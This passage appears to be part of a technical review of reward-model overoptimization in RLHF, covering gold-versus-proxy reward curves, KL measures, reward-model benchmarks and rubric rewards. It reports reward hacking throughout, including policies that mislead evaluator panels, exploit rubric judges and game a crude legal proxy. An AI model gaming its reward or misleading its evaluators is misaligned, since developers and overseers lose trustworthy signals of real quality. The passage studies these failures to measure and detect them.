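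In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different stages of training. A one-point lead in reward-model score corresponds to a predicted lead of about 174 Elo points. The crowdworkers' ratings of the policy improved significantly, but the improvement did not match the prediction. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to a change in the kind of responses the policy wrote.

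### Replacing one gold model with another

Eisenstein and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the gold model because they scored the same policies with two judges. One was T5-XXL, a larger version of the T5 proxies, fine-tuned on the same human preference data. The other was PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those data. For each prompt, they had PaLM 2 compare the policy's response with one from the starting model 16 times, eight with the responses in each order, and took the majority verdict.

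Ensembles scored higher than single reward models with both judges. But after reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgements showed more overoptimization than the fine-tuned judge's, with win rates that fell as KL increased. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge can overestimate performance when it was trained on the same preference data as the proxy. Such an overestimate is expected if the judge and the proxy share errors.

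On ordinary test data from Reddit summaries, T5-XXL predicted 79.5% of human preferences, while the largest proxies averaged 71.4%. Its greater size and accuracy did not make its errors independent of the proxies' errors. Making the gold model much larger than the proxies, as Coste and colleagues did, doesn't stop it from having the same biases from the data.

PaLM 2 had different pretraining and no exposure to the preference data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference between the judges mattered. Its preferences may also differ from those of the human labelers, so its lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

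Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, changed the gold model more systematically. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on versions of the same dataset with different shares of flipped labels. Each model served in turn as gold, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. Pairs with similar rates of agreement could still differ considerably in how much the policy overoptimized. By the same reasoning, a gold model's rate of agreement with people would not show how closely its reward curve matches one based on human judgement.

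The gold judge that Liu, Yu and colleagues used in 2026 is 20 times the size of Gao and colleagues' gold model. Raychev and colleagues' story judge is smaller, but it was trained on readers' votes, which ties it to real people's opinions. Researchers who use either kind of judge still need to check it against human judgements of the responses that optimized policies write.

A panel of judges can be overoptimized too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using the judgements of several evaluator models as the reward. Accuracy rose and then fell while the panel's reward kept increasing. The model seemed to find strategies that misled all the evaluators. Because the panel was the target of training, a judge not used in training might have done better, but the same strategies could mislead that judge too.

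Low correlations between judges don't rule out a joint failure, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes, citing concurrent work by Chen. Suppose three judges each make a mistake on half of all responses, and any two of them err independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the responses, or never.

### Correct answers as gold

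In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with the known solution, so the gold standard doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, used this to check a gold reward model. They repeated the synthetic experiment with proxies trained on different amounts of data, under both best-of-n and PPO. At each stage they recorded the gold model's score and the *pass rate*, the share of problems for which the policy's chosen answer was correct.

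The gold score rose and then fell, and it peaked at a lower KL when the proxy had less training data. The pass rate also showed overoptimization. Because the policies got more answers wrong, the fall in gold score reflects more than disagreement between the two reward models' scores.

Kim and colleagues also ran best-of-n with existing reward models on solutions from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a model trained for mathematics. Overoptimization was much more severe with some reward models than with others, and it set in rapidly with one that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models.

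Like a win rate but unlike a gold reward, a pass rate can't go below zero, so the fitted formulas can describe only part of a pass-rate curve. A pass rate also counts a correct answer with faulty reasoning as a success. More detailed labels can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions, are incorrect.

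A measure of task success can also expose a false gain when optimization changes only the prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment by Wahi in which a modified prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected vocabulary, and its precision in identifying defects did not improve.

### What survives a change of gold

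The rise and fall in score is the finding that holds up best across different standards of judgement, appearing with trained labelers, crowdworkers, noisy simulated annotators, PaLM 2 and correct answers. A fall under one gold model is therefore good reason to suspect a real decline. The lack of a fall is much weaker evidence that there is no decline, because it can also result from errors shared by the proxy and gold models, a strong proxy or too little optimization.

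A better proxy also seems to help whether humans or models do the scoring. Labelers' ratings peaked later and higher when the proxy was a learned reward model than when it was ROUGE, and Bai and colleagues found larger reward models more robust when held-out models did the scoring. These comparisons support the direction of Gao and colleagues' trends but not their logarithmic form, which no one has fitted to human ratings.

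Rankings of training methods are fairly stable across judges, with some important exceptions. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between their simulation's ranking of eleven systems and people's ranking. But the simulated annotators put ChatGPT 15 points ahead of the PPO policy trained on simulated labels, while people put the PPO policy trained on human labels 2 points ahead of ChatGPT. The two judges in Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue test also disagreed about whether length correction improved DPO. Rankings are least reliable when the methods differ in a feature, such as length, that the judges value differently.

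There is little reason to expect the position of the peak, its height or the fitted coefficients to be the same for human judgement as for a gold model. In the invented example, the gold model shares half of the proxy's error, and its curve peaks twice as high and twice as far from the reference policy as the human curve. A developer who trains to the peak of a gold curve could therefore train well past the peak of the human curve.

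People can check a few points near the gold peak at moderate cost. In AlpacaFarm, 805 crowdworker comparisons cost $242, or about 30 cents each. At that price, the 2,500 comparisons needed for a standard error of one percentage point would cost about $750, and checking five points on the curve would cost under $4,000. Tasks that require expert knowledge or long reading would cost much more.

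## Can a curve be reduced to a number that compares methods and reward models?

A developer choosing between two reward models, or between best-of-n and PPO, would like a single number for each option instead of a pair of curves. Several such numbers exist, but which option looks better can depend on the number used. Some also depend on what the horizontal axis measures, and KL divergence is a poor axis for comparing different methods.

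### KL as a yardstick

KL works well within a single method, and Gao and colleagues got clean trends from it for best-of-n and PPO separately. But PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n draws every sample from the reference policy, and doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats of KL. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and doubling the steps roughly quadruples it.

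A policy's KL from the reference policy can also grow through changes that don't affect reward. Suppose that in each answer the reference policy makes ten independent choices between two equally likely words, such as "big" and "large", and that neither reward model's score depends on these choices. A policy that always makes the same ten choices has a KL of 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, with no change in either reward. A policy that gives only the best thousandth of the reference policy's responses has almost exactly the same KL.

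Conversely, a small move in KL can matter a lot. A policy that goes from giving dangerous advice in 0.01% of its answers to 1% has moved only 0.04 nats. Gao and colleagues make both points in general terms and advise against using KL to compare how much optimization different methods have applied.

Best-of-n is hard to beat by this measure. If proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average proxy score by more than σ√(2K). For n = 1,000 this limit is 3.44σ, and best-of-n gains 3.24σ, or 94% of it. PPO can therefore do only slightly better at the same KL, and it can fall behind if it uses KL on changes that don't raise the proxy score. However, PPO can reach KL divergences that would require an infeasible number of samples with best-of-n.

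The KL values for best-of-n can also be too high, because the usual formula gives only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long answers δ might be one in a billion, which limits the error at n = 1,000 to 0.002 nats. For short answers the error can be large. If the response the proxy scores highest makes up 1% of the reference policy's output, best-of-1,000 almost always picks it. The true KL is then ln 100, or 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. The formula's value keeps growing as n increases, but the true KL stays at 4.6.

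The paper proposes an estimate based on the reference policy's probability for each selected response, which is easy to compute for a language model. The estimate never exceeds the value given by the usual formula. Using it would move some best-of-n curves to the left, increasing the contrast with PPO.

### Plotting gold against proxy reward

Gao and colleagues also plotted the gold reward directly against the proxy reward, which both methods optimize. On this plot, best-of-n and PPO look much more alike. PPO starts with a larger proxy-gold gap, so it needs more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher. Both curves eventually fall, whereas independent, normally distributed noise alone would give a straight rising line.

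The proxy axis works best for comparing methods that optimize against the same proxy. Scores from different proxies are in different units, so comparing them requires recalibration. Direct preference methods such as DPO can't be plotted because they have no separate proxy.

Stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis moves the gold peak sideways but doesn't change its height, so peak height is the safest number for comparing PPO with best-of-n, provided the same gold model scores both and both runs go far enough to reach their peaks.

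### One pair of curves, two rankings

More summaries are available for comparing two reward models under the same method, but they can conflict, as an invented pair of best-of-n curves shows. In this example, both reward models are recalibrated to the gold model's scale, and the experiment stops at d = 3, which is 9 nats or about 22,000 samples.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
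| Gold reward | d(1 − 0.2d) | d(0.5 − 0.06d) |
| Proxy reward | d | 0.6d |
| Highest gold reward up to d = 3 | **1.25** | 0.96 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | **beyond 9 nats** |
| Drop from the peak at d = 3 | 0.05 | **none** |
| Proxy-gold gap at d = 3 | 1.80 | **0.84** |
| Area between the curves ÷ area under the gold curve | 0.67 | **0.58** |

Bold entries mark the better result. Model A is better only on the height of the peak, yet it produces more gold reward than B at every point of the experiment. B looks robust because its scores predict only small gains and it improves the responses slowly. In the extreme case, recalibration would multiply the scores of a completely random reward model by almost zero, so the model would show no gap and no drop despite being useless.

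The gap still helps show how far a developer can trust the proxy score as a forecast. At the end of the experiment, A's proxy score predicts a gain of 3 points and the actual gain is 1.2, while B's predicts 1.8 and the actual gain is 0.96. But most developers would rather have a larger gain than a good forecast of a small one.

Peak height has a weakness too, because a developer without gold scores doesn't know where to stop. Someone who always draws a fixed number of samples should compare the gold reward at that number, and the ranking can depend on which number it is. A's gold reward is higher than B's up to d = 3.57, or nearly a million samples, and lower after that.

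The KL at the peak is the hardest of these numbers to measure because the curve is flat at the top. A's gold reward is within 4% of its maximum anywhere from 4 to 9 nats, so noise of that size would leave the location of the peak very uncertain but hardly affect its estimated height.

### How much of the possible gain remains

Another approach is to compare the policy with one trained directly on the gold reward. Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and let each serve as gold in turn, call their version the *normalised drop ratio*:

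(gold reward after optimizing the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimizing the gold model − starting gold reward)

A higher value is better, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model would have, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the policy got worse. In the invented example, best-of-22,000 sampling with the gold model would gain about 4 points if gold scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The ratios at d = 3 would then be 0.30 for A and 0.24 for B, so A ranks first on this measure.

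Wen and colleagues first wanted to compare each policy with the best one possible within the same KL limit. Nobody can compute that policy, and KL is hard to control during training, so they instead trained both policies with the same settings, which can leave the two at different KL divergences. The ratio also describes only the final policy, so it doesn't show whether the gold reward was higher earlier.

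They then tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts this ratio. Accuracy here is the share of test comparisons in which the proxy prefers the same response as the gold model. The test used 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, with best-of-1,280 and with PPO without a KL penalty:

| Correlation between accuracy and the ratio | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
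| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, although a correlation of 0.75 is substantial by most standards. Their stronger evidence is that policies trained on equally accurate reward models ended up with quite different ratios. For PPO, a Pearson correlation of 0.64 means accuracy accounts for about 41% of the variance. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent pairs would. In a separate test of KL penalties, the Spearman correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61, which suggests small differences between such correlations mean little.

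For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test set paired middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, it predicted best when the test set paired very good responses with middling ones. This fits the idea that PPO moves the policy further, so mistakes among the best responses matter more.

Labelling five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, but with a fixed labelling budget, the extra responses gave PPO no significant advantage. Calibration error, which measures the gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy, was a very weak predictor, with Spearman correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

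### Why equal accuracy can hide different curves

Wen and colleagues also define a "degree of overoptimization" as the gold reward divided by the proxy reward, with both starting from zero. A higher value is again better. If the proxy's only error is independent, normally distributed noise, this ratio equals the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance, and accuracy completely determines it.

They calculated the relationship numerically, but there is also an exact formula. Take the difference in gold score between two random responses and the difference in proxy score between the same two. These differences are jointly normal, and the square of their correlation is the ratio. The proxy is accurate when both differences have the same sign. A standard result for normal variables gives the probability of this, which leads to

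ratio = sin²(180° × (accuracy − ½)).

| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Under these assumptions, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% nearly doubles the gold reward for a given proxy reward. The gold curve also never falls, so a developer would need to know only the accuracy.

The measured best-of-n results included clear exceptions. When the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, the gold reward hardly fell against any proxy. When the gold model was trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably against nearly every proxy, even though accuracies were similar. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to Goodhart effects other than noise. Accuracy averages over ordinary pairs of responses, so it can miss errors concentrated among the few responses that strong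 optimization selects.

(The horizontal positions on these curves aren't comparable with Gao and colleagues' either. Wen and colleagues used base-2 logarithms for KL, and with that change the usual formula gives 9.3 for n = 1,280 instead of 6.2 nats.)

### The area between the curves

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, summarize the whole curve instead of its end. They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n parabola to a gold curve f and a proxy curve g and calculate

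γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f),

from d = 0 to the largest d measured. They also call this the degree of overoptimization, but here a lower value is better.

It is not entirely clear what the two curves show, but f seems to show the gold scores of the responses the gold standard chooses, and g the gold scores of those the proxy chooses. Kim and colleagues describe letting a reward model choose the responses and then scoring its choices by the gold standard, whereas Gao and colleagues plot the gold and proxy scores of the same responses. The reported values also support this reading, because γ is close to 1 for the worst reward models, as it should be if g barely rises above zero.

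This difference can reverse the ranking of two models. In the invented example, the gap between gold and proxy scores gives 0.67 for A and 0.58 for B, which favours B. If f is instead a straight line that reaches 4 points at d = 3, and g is each model's gold curve, γ is 0.55 for A and 0.72 for B, which favours A.

On the second reading, γ measures the share of the possible gain that the proxy loses, averaged over the curve, while Wen and colleagues' ratio measures the share that remains at the end. Both can show a loss even if the gold reward never falls. For example, a proxy whose gold curve rises steadily at half the possible rate has a γ of 0.5 without any overoptimization in the strict sense.

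Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 existing reward models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, so testing one reward model took over 500,000 evaluations. They used two gold standards: the reward model that had performed best in best-of-64, and the correctness of the final answer. They then compared γ with the accuracy of policies optimized by best-of-64 and by PPO. The results for six of the reward models, with correctness as gold and MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, were:

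| Reward model | γ | Accuracy with best-of-64 | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.42 | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.46 | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.78 | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.80 | 35.6% | 29.2% |
| OASST-RM-Pythia-1.4B | 0.99 | 26.2% | 26.0% |

γ is very closely related to best-of-64 results, but this is almost guaranteed, because best-of-64 on the same problems is in effect one point on the curve that determines γ. Better evidence is that the relationship also held on Gaokao-math, a separate set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams.

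For PPO, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in accuracy. That result comes from only ten reward models, and the policies trained with them scored between 26.0% and 30.2%. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Eurus has almost twice the γ of Skywork, yet PPO produced nearly equal accuracy with both.

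(With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the choice of gold standard appears to make almost no difference to the rankings. But for 12 of the 13 reward models other than the gold one, the printed γ under correctness is 1.76 times the γ under the gold reward model. Independent measurements would hardly produce so constant a ratio, so this agreement isn't good evidence that the two gold standards are interchangeable.)

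### Designing a cheaper test

Because γ is so expensive to measure, Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that could predict it from a few comparisons per problem. They tried 16 designs, varying who wrote the correct and incorrect solutions, how many of each there were and how to score the reward model. Five of the designs show the pattern:

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring rule | Variation in γ explained |
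|---|---|---|---|
| One by a human | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 3% |
| One by a human, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 82% |
| One by GPT-4o in three styles | One by GPT-4o in three styles | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 41% |
| Three by different models | Three by different models | Share of pairs ranked correctly | 89% |
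| Three by different models | Three by different models | Every correct solution must beat every incorrect one | 94% |

The first row is the mathematics test in RewardBench. Its human solutions average 219 tokens, while machine-written solutions average 407, so a reward model can do well just by preferring short answers. The Pythia reward model, which has the worst γ, scored 95.1% on this test but 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which has one of the best γ values, scored only 66.4% on the original test.

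The third row is the design of *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that varies the style of answers to test whether style skews reward models' scores. *RM-Bench* reports that reward models that scored higher on it gave larger best-of-n gains in programming and mathematics. Kim and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, since explaining 41% of the variation still means a correlation of about 0.64. But answers from several models, which were more varied than one model's answers in several styles, predicted γ better.

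Kim and colleagues warn against choosing whichever benchmark design predicts γ best. One design explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results, while another that predicted γ better explained only 74%. They interpret this as Goodhart's law applying to the benchmark itself, and recommend using γ to check benchmarks rather than as a goal. With so few policies trained by PPO, this difference is weak evidence of such an effect. The warning also makes sense because they measure γ with best-of-n, and PPO explores different responses.

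The preferred design also worked outside mathematics, though less clearly. In a test with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, it predicted programming results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench. For safety, its ranking of the reward models agreed reasonably well with the results (a Spearman correlation above 0.6), but the linear relationship was not significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

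### What benchmark scores predict

Some benchmarks include a short curve of their own. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines human votes from Chatbot Arena with questions that a program can check. For the second part, four language models each wrote 32 responses per question. A reward model picks the best of K responses for every K from 1 to 32, and the benchmark reduces the resulting curve to three numbers:

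- the highest score anywhere on the curve;
- the score at K = 32;
- the average squared difference between the score of the chosen response and that of the best available one.

Frick and colleagues point out that the highest score on a curve hardly reflects overoptimization. But subtracting the final score from the highest gives the drop from the peak. On a set of programming problems, the scores for many reward models started to fall within 32 samples.

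The third number is also an area between curves. When answers are either right or wrong, the squared difference is 1 if the reward model picked a wrong answer when a correct one was available, and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore the mean distance between the reward model's curve and a perfect judge's curve. Every K counts equally, so K = 17 to 32 gets half the weight, although it covers only the last 13% of the range in d. Kim and colleagues weight equal steps in d equally, so the two measures could rank the same reward models differently.

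Frick and colleagues argue that 32 samples move the policy about as far in KL as PPO would. But best-of-32 reaches only 2.5 nats, while PPO runs in overoptimization experiments often reach tens or hundreds. KL is also a poor way to match the two methods. Even if the gold score hasn't fallen by 32 samples, a long PPO run could still overoptimize the reward model.

Frick and colleagues checked their measures against people's opinions by training the same language model with several reward models and collecting human votes on the results through Chatbot Arena. Among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Wen and colleagues had found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to select better best-of-32 responses, as judged by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true, because a benchmark may separate good reward models from poor ones and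 still fail to rank the best.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by asking reward models to find the one good response among four, mostly for prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets credit for keeping the differences among correct answers smaller than the margin between correct and incorrect ones. Large differences among correct answers would give a policy an incentive to give the same favoured answer every time.

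Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with best-of-n results but are a less reliable guide to PPO. Malik and colleagues found that PPO could do significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model had a high score. A reward model therefore can't have one score that holds for every policy trained with PPO, and a developer would need to test the reward model together with the policy it will train. The study compared the quality of the resulting policies, so it doesn't test whether the benchmark predicts where a gold curve peaks or how steeply it falls.

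## Could these curves serve as a general measure of failure in RLHF?

A general measure would need a trustworthy reference standard and a scale that means the same thing across tasks and training methods. It would also need to detect rare but severe failures and be usable during a real training run, while developers can still stop it. Gold-versus-proxy curves are practical enough for real runs, but they fall short on the other three requirements.

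The curves require only a proxy reward, a better judge not used in training, and a measure of how far optimization has gone. The proxy need not be a learned reward model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine reinforcement-learning settings. In five of them, training on the proxy led to *reward hacking*, which means raising a proxy reward at the expense of the true goal. However, some of the true rewards collapsed suddenly, which the smooth two-coefficient formulas would not predict.

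Developers also have few alternatives to a separate gold evaluation, since neither the proxy reward nor the KL divergence shows when quality starts to fall. Yet *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that they often skip it or run it only at the end.

### Rubrics as the proxy

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers increasingly use rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, each with a weight w. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

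reward = (sum of w × s) / (sum of w).

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics. The proxy judge was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and the gold judge was a stronger model, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The gold judge costs about 20 times as much as the proxy, which is too expensive for grading every training response but affordable for periodic checks.

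Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the gap between the two curves, because one judge may be more lenient. They rely instead on the curves diverging, since constant leniency shifts a judge's whole curve but can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises. A gold judge whose bias depends on the kind of answer could still make the gold curve fall when quality hasn't, so they also compared the two judges' verdicts on each criterion at step 600. The proxy judge counted 41.5% of the medical criteria as met when the gold judge didn't, while the reverse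 happened for only 2.5%. This imbalance is consistent with exploitation of the proxy, but it doesn't prove the gold judge right.

The paper is named after its remedy, which removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so no criterion counts every time. With about half the criteria removed, the peak gold score hardly changed, but the later average rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science prompts.

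Nearly all of these results come from single runs, which chance can affect considerably. The largest medical gain, from 23.2% to 26.2%, came from a 4-billion-parameter model, but a repeat run with the same settings averaged 23.1%, which is no gain. The scale is also specific to this experiment because the horizontal axis counts training steps, so a run with a different learning rate may not peak near step 240.

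### A legal test with a crude proxy

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the same Qwen3 model with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. Early in training, they measured accuracy on 84 held-out cases:

| Training step (of 476) | KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 50% |
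| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 33% |

The fall is 14 cases, a little over two standard errors, and no rise precedes it. Three points are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

The KL values are so small that the policy seems to have deteriorated with almost no movement, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the fall in accuracy. If the values are in nats per response, the √(KL/2) bound on how far an average can shift limits the change in accuracy to about 6 points by step 45 and 2 points by step 15, so the two accuracies should differ by at most 8 points, not 17. Chance or a difference between training and test cases might account for the rest. But GRPO software often logs KL as an average per token. If these are per-token values, the policy had moved by roughly 1 nat on a response of about 140 tokens at step 45, which is large enough to allow the fall. KL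 can be compared across studies only if they use the same unit.

By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 cases had dropped from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because responses were missing the answer. The instructions asked for the answer in the last line, and the responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy had learned to avoid answering or ran out of space.

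How bad the result looks depends on the scoring rule. The policy's accuracy collapsed during training, from 50% to 7.2%, but its average "true reward" fell only slightly, from 0.10 to about 0.03. This reward gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and the share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 3.7%.

### Correlation as a running measure

Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the latest 128 responses. They expect it to be near 1 while the proxy tracks the true reward, and near 0 or below once it stops doing so. In their run, the correlation stayed near 0 and ended at −0.020, while the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. With 128 responses, the standard error is about 0.09, so the final value is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was never high, so it mainly shows that this proxy had little to do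 with correctness from the start.

For a better proxy, the correlation could be more informative. Consider the policies that are optimal under a KL penalty. Their probabilities are proportional to π_ref × exp(λr), where r is the proxy reward and λ grows as the penalty weakens. If g is the gold reward, differentiating its average with respect to λ gives

slope of the average gold reward = average of (g × r) − (average of g) × (average of r).

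All the averages are over the current policy's responses to one prompt. The right-hand side is the covariance of the two rewards, which has the same sign as their correlation. The gold reward therefore rises while the correlation is positive and peaks when the correlation reaches zero.

Best-of-n sampling follows a slightly different path, but the earlier example with five possible responses shows the same pattern:

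| n | True reward | Correlation between proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 8 (the peak) | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.50 | −0.97 |

A developer who saw the correlation between proxy and gold rewards shrinking could stop training before the gold reward fell. Measuring this correlation requires gold scores for several responses to the same prompt, because differences between prompts can create or hide a correlation. With eight responses per prompt, Sahoo and Shenk's window of 128 responses mixes 16 prompts. The correlation also stops being informative when either reward stops varying, and the true reward hardly varies once a policy hardly ever answers.

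Their other measure, the *regret gap*, is the gain in proxy reward minus a rescaled gain in true reward. They set the scale using the first tenth of training, assuming that both rewards rise together during that period. The fall in accuracy from 50% to 33% happened within that tenth, so the final regret gap of about 1.1 has no clear meaning.

### Failures outside the curves

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compiled a list of 23 problems that still works as a checklist. They regard 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require something other than RLHF. The table sorts all 23 by what a gold curve could show about them, with the fundamental ones in italics:

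| What a gold curve can show | Problems |
|---|---|
| The failure itself | careless labelling mistakes; *reward models that generalize badly*; *reward hacking*; the difficulty of evaluating reward models; shifts caused by training the reward model and policy together; labels too old for the current policy |
| The failure, if the gold judge doesn't share the labelers' limits | unrepresentative labelers; labelers with harmful biases; labelers who see only part of the situation; *tasks too hard for people to judge*; *people whom the policy misleads* |
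| The failure, if the test prompts provoke it | labels that an attacker has poisoned; unrepresentative training conversations; adversarial attacks on the policy; *poor performance in new situations*; *power-seeking* |
| Only a difference between two curves | *the trade-off between cheap and careful labels*; *the trade-off between simple and rich feedback*; ineffective policy training |
| Little or nothing | *personal values that no reward function captures*; *disagreement between people*; biases from pretraining; loss of diversity |

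Biases from pretraining are in the last row because researchers set both curves to zero at the reference policy, even if that policy already favours one political view.

**Mistaken feedback.** A gold standard can repeat the labelers' errors, as in the experiments on deceived evaluators. Casper and colleagues give an example without deception. An evaluator always values answers of type A at 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. A then wins 60% of comparisons, although its average rating is 1 and B's is 4.

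A gold model fitted to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. If training moves the policy from B to A, the gold curve rises by 0.41 while the evaluator's average rating falls from 4 to 1.

The same comparisons could come from a population in which 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. The gold curve would again rise by 0.41, and it wouldn't show that 40% of people now get an answer they like less. Casper and colleagues note that current methods treat disagreement as noise, so the majority wins. Researchers could train a gold model for each group and draw separate curves, but someone would still have to decide how much one group's gain justifies another's loss.

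Gold reward curves can miss rare harms because they plot an average. Suppose training raises the gold reward by 0.5 points on ordinary prompts, but one response in 10,000 becomes dangerous and loses 100 points. The average still rises by 0.49. Even if the gold judge can recognize every dangerous response, a test with 1,000 responses probably won't include one, since the chance is only about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 responses. Counting rare harms on prompts chosen to provoke them is far more efficient than averaging rewards over ordinary prompts.

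Even when the rewards are correct, a policy can learn the wrong goal if the true goal coincides with something else during training. Curves measured on the training prompts would not reveal this. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy scored 98.0% from the proxy judge on the training prompts without dropout and 97.6% with half the criteria removed, so the two versions look alike until they are tested on other prompts. But all the gold scores come from new prompts, so the fall in gold score could combine exploitation of the judge with poor transfer from the training prompts, and the experiment can't separate the two.

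The gold score doesn't measure diversity because it rates one response at a time. A policy that gives everyone the same good story scores as well as one that writes many different good stories. Casper and colleagues note that such narrowing can be desirable. For example, a model that is 90% sure the answer is yes should always say "probably" rather than say "no" one time in ten. Variety is easy to measure separately. Yang and colleagues tracked the entropy of the policy's token choices, which is higher when those choices are more varied. Late in science training, entropy averaged 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it, and the answers of the policy trained without dropout had turned into templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

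### Formal definitions of reward hacking

A formal definition could in principle provide a measure that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average rewards under the two functions. In other words, some change of policy improves one reward and worsens the other.

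This condition is very easy to meet. For example, three responses could have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so that the proxy ranks them perfectly. A policy that gives the best response 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time has an average true reward of 1.2 and an average proxy reward of 0.8. A policy that always gives the middle response scores 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Yet best-of-n sampling with this proxy would do no harm at any n, because it uses only the proxy's ranking, which is correct.

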